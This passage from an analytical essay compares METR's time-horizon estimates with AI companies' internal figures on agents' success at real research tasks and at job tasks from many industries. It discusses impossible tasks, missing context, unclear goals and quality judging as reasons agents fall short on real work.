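The extrapolation in the last row gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 for OpenAI and by 177 for Google gives 12 minutes and 9 minutes. So on real work in these companies, agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about ten minutes.

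The ratios in the last row are about four times as large as those in the first because they compare the companies' results with the strongest models available instead of the same models. The extrapolation may also be too high. It puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, but METR's new tests in November found 50% horizons of at most 27 hours for public models. Under the half-life model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours. These estimates are still 25 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

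The gap is smaller at 50% success, probably about twelvefold rather than 133-fold. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. That difference would still surprise anyone who expected from the chart alone that agents could do three days of a researcher's work.

The two comparisons differ so much because OpenAI's agents fail at many short tasks. If their failure rate per minute were constant and they completed 46% of three-hour tasks, they would complete about 95% of 12-minute tasks, but they complete 80%. Something other than length must cause many of these failures.

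Naam also argues that real horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% since March is less clear evidence. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the 50% horizon grew from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours, a little less than double. But if success declines as slowly with task length as OpenAI's figures suggest, the horizon grew about fourfold. METR's doubling time predicts roughly the same growth over seven months, so performance on real work could be improving at that pace from a much lower starting point.

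### Objections to Naam's comparison

In his essay, Naam responds to several objections, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The mismatch with METR's November results gives this objection some support, but the gap doesn't depend on ECI, because it also appears when OpenAI's figures are compared directly with METR's.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which outsiders can't easily check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, though it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible and wants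 Anthropic to publish the kind of data OpenAI has released.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to find the bug behind a disappointing result when there is no bug. Such tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 10 hours on tasks that someone could complete, and a certain share of tasks of every length is impossible:

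| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10% | 8.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 15% | 7.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 19% | 7.0 hours | 11 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%, and the 80% horizon drops to zero. A very short 80% horizon may reflect what people ask for more than how long an agent can work reliably. But the 50% horizon in the example never falls below 7 hours, so impossible tasks alone would not easily reduce a horizon from 27 hours to two. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share of impossible tasks.

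METR had conceded much of Naam's point before the essay appeared. In its explanation of time horizons, METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". A twelvefold or even hundredfold gap would fit that range. Naam's evidence therefore counts mainly against forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of work in general. Naam acknowledges that METR knows about the problem and has been trying to fix it.

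### Job tasks from 55 industries

Research at AI companies covers a narrow range of work, and the people who do it know how to use agents. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at UC Berkeley, covers a much wider range of jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that more than 250 professionals from 55 industries supplied 1,490 assignments that would normally take hours to weeks, including legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main developers, wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027.

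The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. It completed 8.6% of the hardest group, where the average across all systems was 2.6% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed none. More computation did not reliably help. One configuration used 763 million tokens, at a cost of $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

An assignment earned no credit if any part was missing or wrong, so the results may understate the quality of the work. If a typical assignment had ten independent requirements, an agent that met each of them 87.5% of the time would complete 26% of assignments. A lawyer might still be glad to have a draft that meets nearly nine of ten requirements, as long as the missed one is quick to find.

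These results are from July, and stronger models have come out since. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, so current models would very likely do better on the Berkeley assignments, but probably not perfectly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores of all models.

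### Why agents do worse on real work

Part of the twelvefold gap may come from how METR and OpenAI estimate the time a person needs for a task. METR times people who are new to a project, which it says probably makes its tasks look longer than they would be for an expert who does similar work every day. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at three hours might take one of METR's contractors a full day. METR would then rate the same work as much longer, and some of the gap would reflect this difference in timing rather than a difference in what the agent can do.

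The agent may also lack knowledge that the person assigning the task has. Suppose a researcher asks it to repeat last week's experiment with a larger model. The researcher remembers that one server gives unreliable results and that a colleague has since replaced the dataset. If none of this is in the files, the agent can follow the request exactly and still produce a useless result. METR's tasks avoid this problem because the instructions contain what the agent needs.

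An unclear goal is a separate problem from missing context, because no document can settle what nobody has decided yet. A request to make code faster leaves open whether the results may change slightly, or how much memory the program may use. A person would ask, or make a choice and expect to revise it. Under OpenAI's standard, a question from the agent might count as a need for intervention even when asking is sensible. METR found in its original study of time horizons that agents did worse on messier tasks.

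People also judge work by more than whether it passes a test. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with software. A program may give the right output and still be so hard to read that the next programmer has to rewrite it. Strict judging can be unfair, as it was in ShellBench's dinner task.

These explanations call for different remedies. If context is missing, the agent needs better records. If goals are unclear, people need to discuss them more beforehand. Poor quality requires better models or closer review. If a task is impossible, the most an agent can do is recognise this early and report it.

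The companies could find out how much each cause contributes by giving a sample of delegated tasks to a second researcher from another team, with the same instructions the agent received. Tasks that neither could complete may be impossible or badly described. If the agent succeeded at some of them after getting the project's notes and messages, missing context probably caused its earlier failures. A reviewer who didn't know who had done the work could judge both results by the same standard. A hundred tasks of about three hours each would take about 300 hours of researchers' time, not counting review.
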